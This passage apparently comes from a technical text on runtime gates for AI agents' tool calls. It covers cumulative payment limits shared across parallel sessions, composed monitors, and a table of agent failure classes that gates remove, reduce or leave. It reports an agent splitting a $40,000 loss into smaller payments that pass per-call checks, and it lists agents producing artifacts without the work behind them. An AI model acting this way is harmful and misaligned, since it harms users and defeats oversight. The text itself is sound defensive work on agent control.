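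Other combinations add up to harm gradually. The $40,000 that Llama sent consisted of four payments of $10,000. A gate could add up recent payments before allowing the next one. For a payment of x dollars, the rule might be

allow only if x + total sent in the last 24 hours ≤ limit.

With a limit of $15,000, the first payment would go through, but the gate would block the second because it would bring the total to $20,000. The user would lose $10,000 instead of $40,000.

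The gate has to keep this total somewhere that outlasts a single session. Carter sometimes ran twelve sessions at once. If each had its own total, the agents could together send twelve times the limit without triggering any gate. A shared total solves this, with a lock so that two payments can't both use the last of the allowance. The experiment launcher's approvals use the same kind of lock.

Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their policies at once, so a team can add a small rule for each sequence it fears without weakening the existing rules. But someone has to think of each sequence first. An agent with thirty tools has 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 possible sequences of three calls, before counting the arguments, and nearly all of them are harmless.

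### What a gate would have to observe

In this table, "removes" assumes that the gate is correct and that every relevant call passes through it.

| Failure class | What a gate would have to observe | Effect of gating |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden call, such as cancelling a partly flown trip | The proposed call and the current record | Removes |
| Acting before a required step | A reliable record of the earlier step | Removes, for the call that depends on it |
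| Duty never carried out, such as notifying a customer | The end of every run, including runs that crash | Reduces |
| Missed deadline | The clock, which it can't stop | Leaves |
| Unequal treatment of similar customers | What the agent did, or would have done, in other runs | Leaves, unless a stricter rule replaces the original |
| Breach of a rule about meaning or quality | What the words mean and how good the work is | Leaves with fixed rules; reduces if a model or a person judges |
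| Artifact without the work behind it | How the agent produced it, or its results on unseen tests | Reduces |
| Permitted but wrong action | What the user wanted in this case | Reduces if the gate ties the action to a specific request; otherwise leaves |
| Harm in text | The whole reply before anyone reads it, and whether it is true | Leaves if the gate checks only tool calls; reduces if it checks replies |
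| Harmful sequence of permitted steps | The history of all related sessions | Removes sequences that someone has described in advance; leaves the rest |
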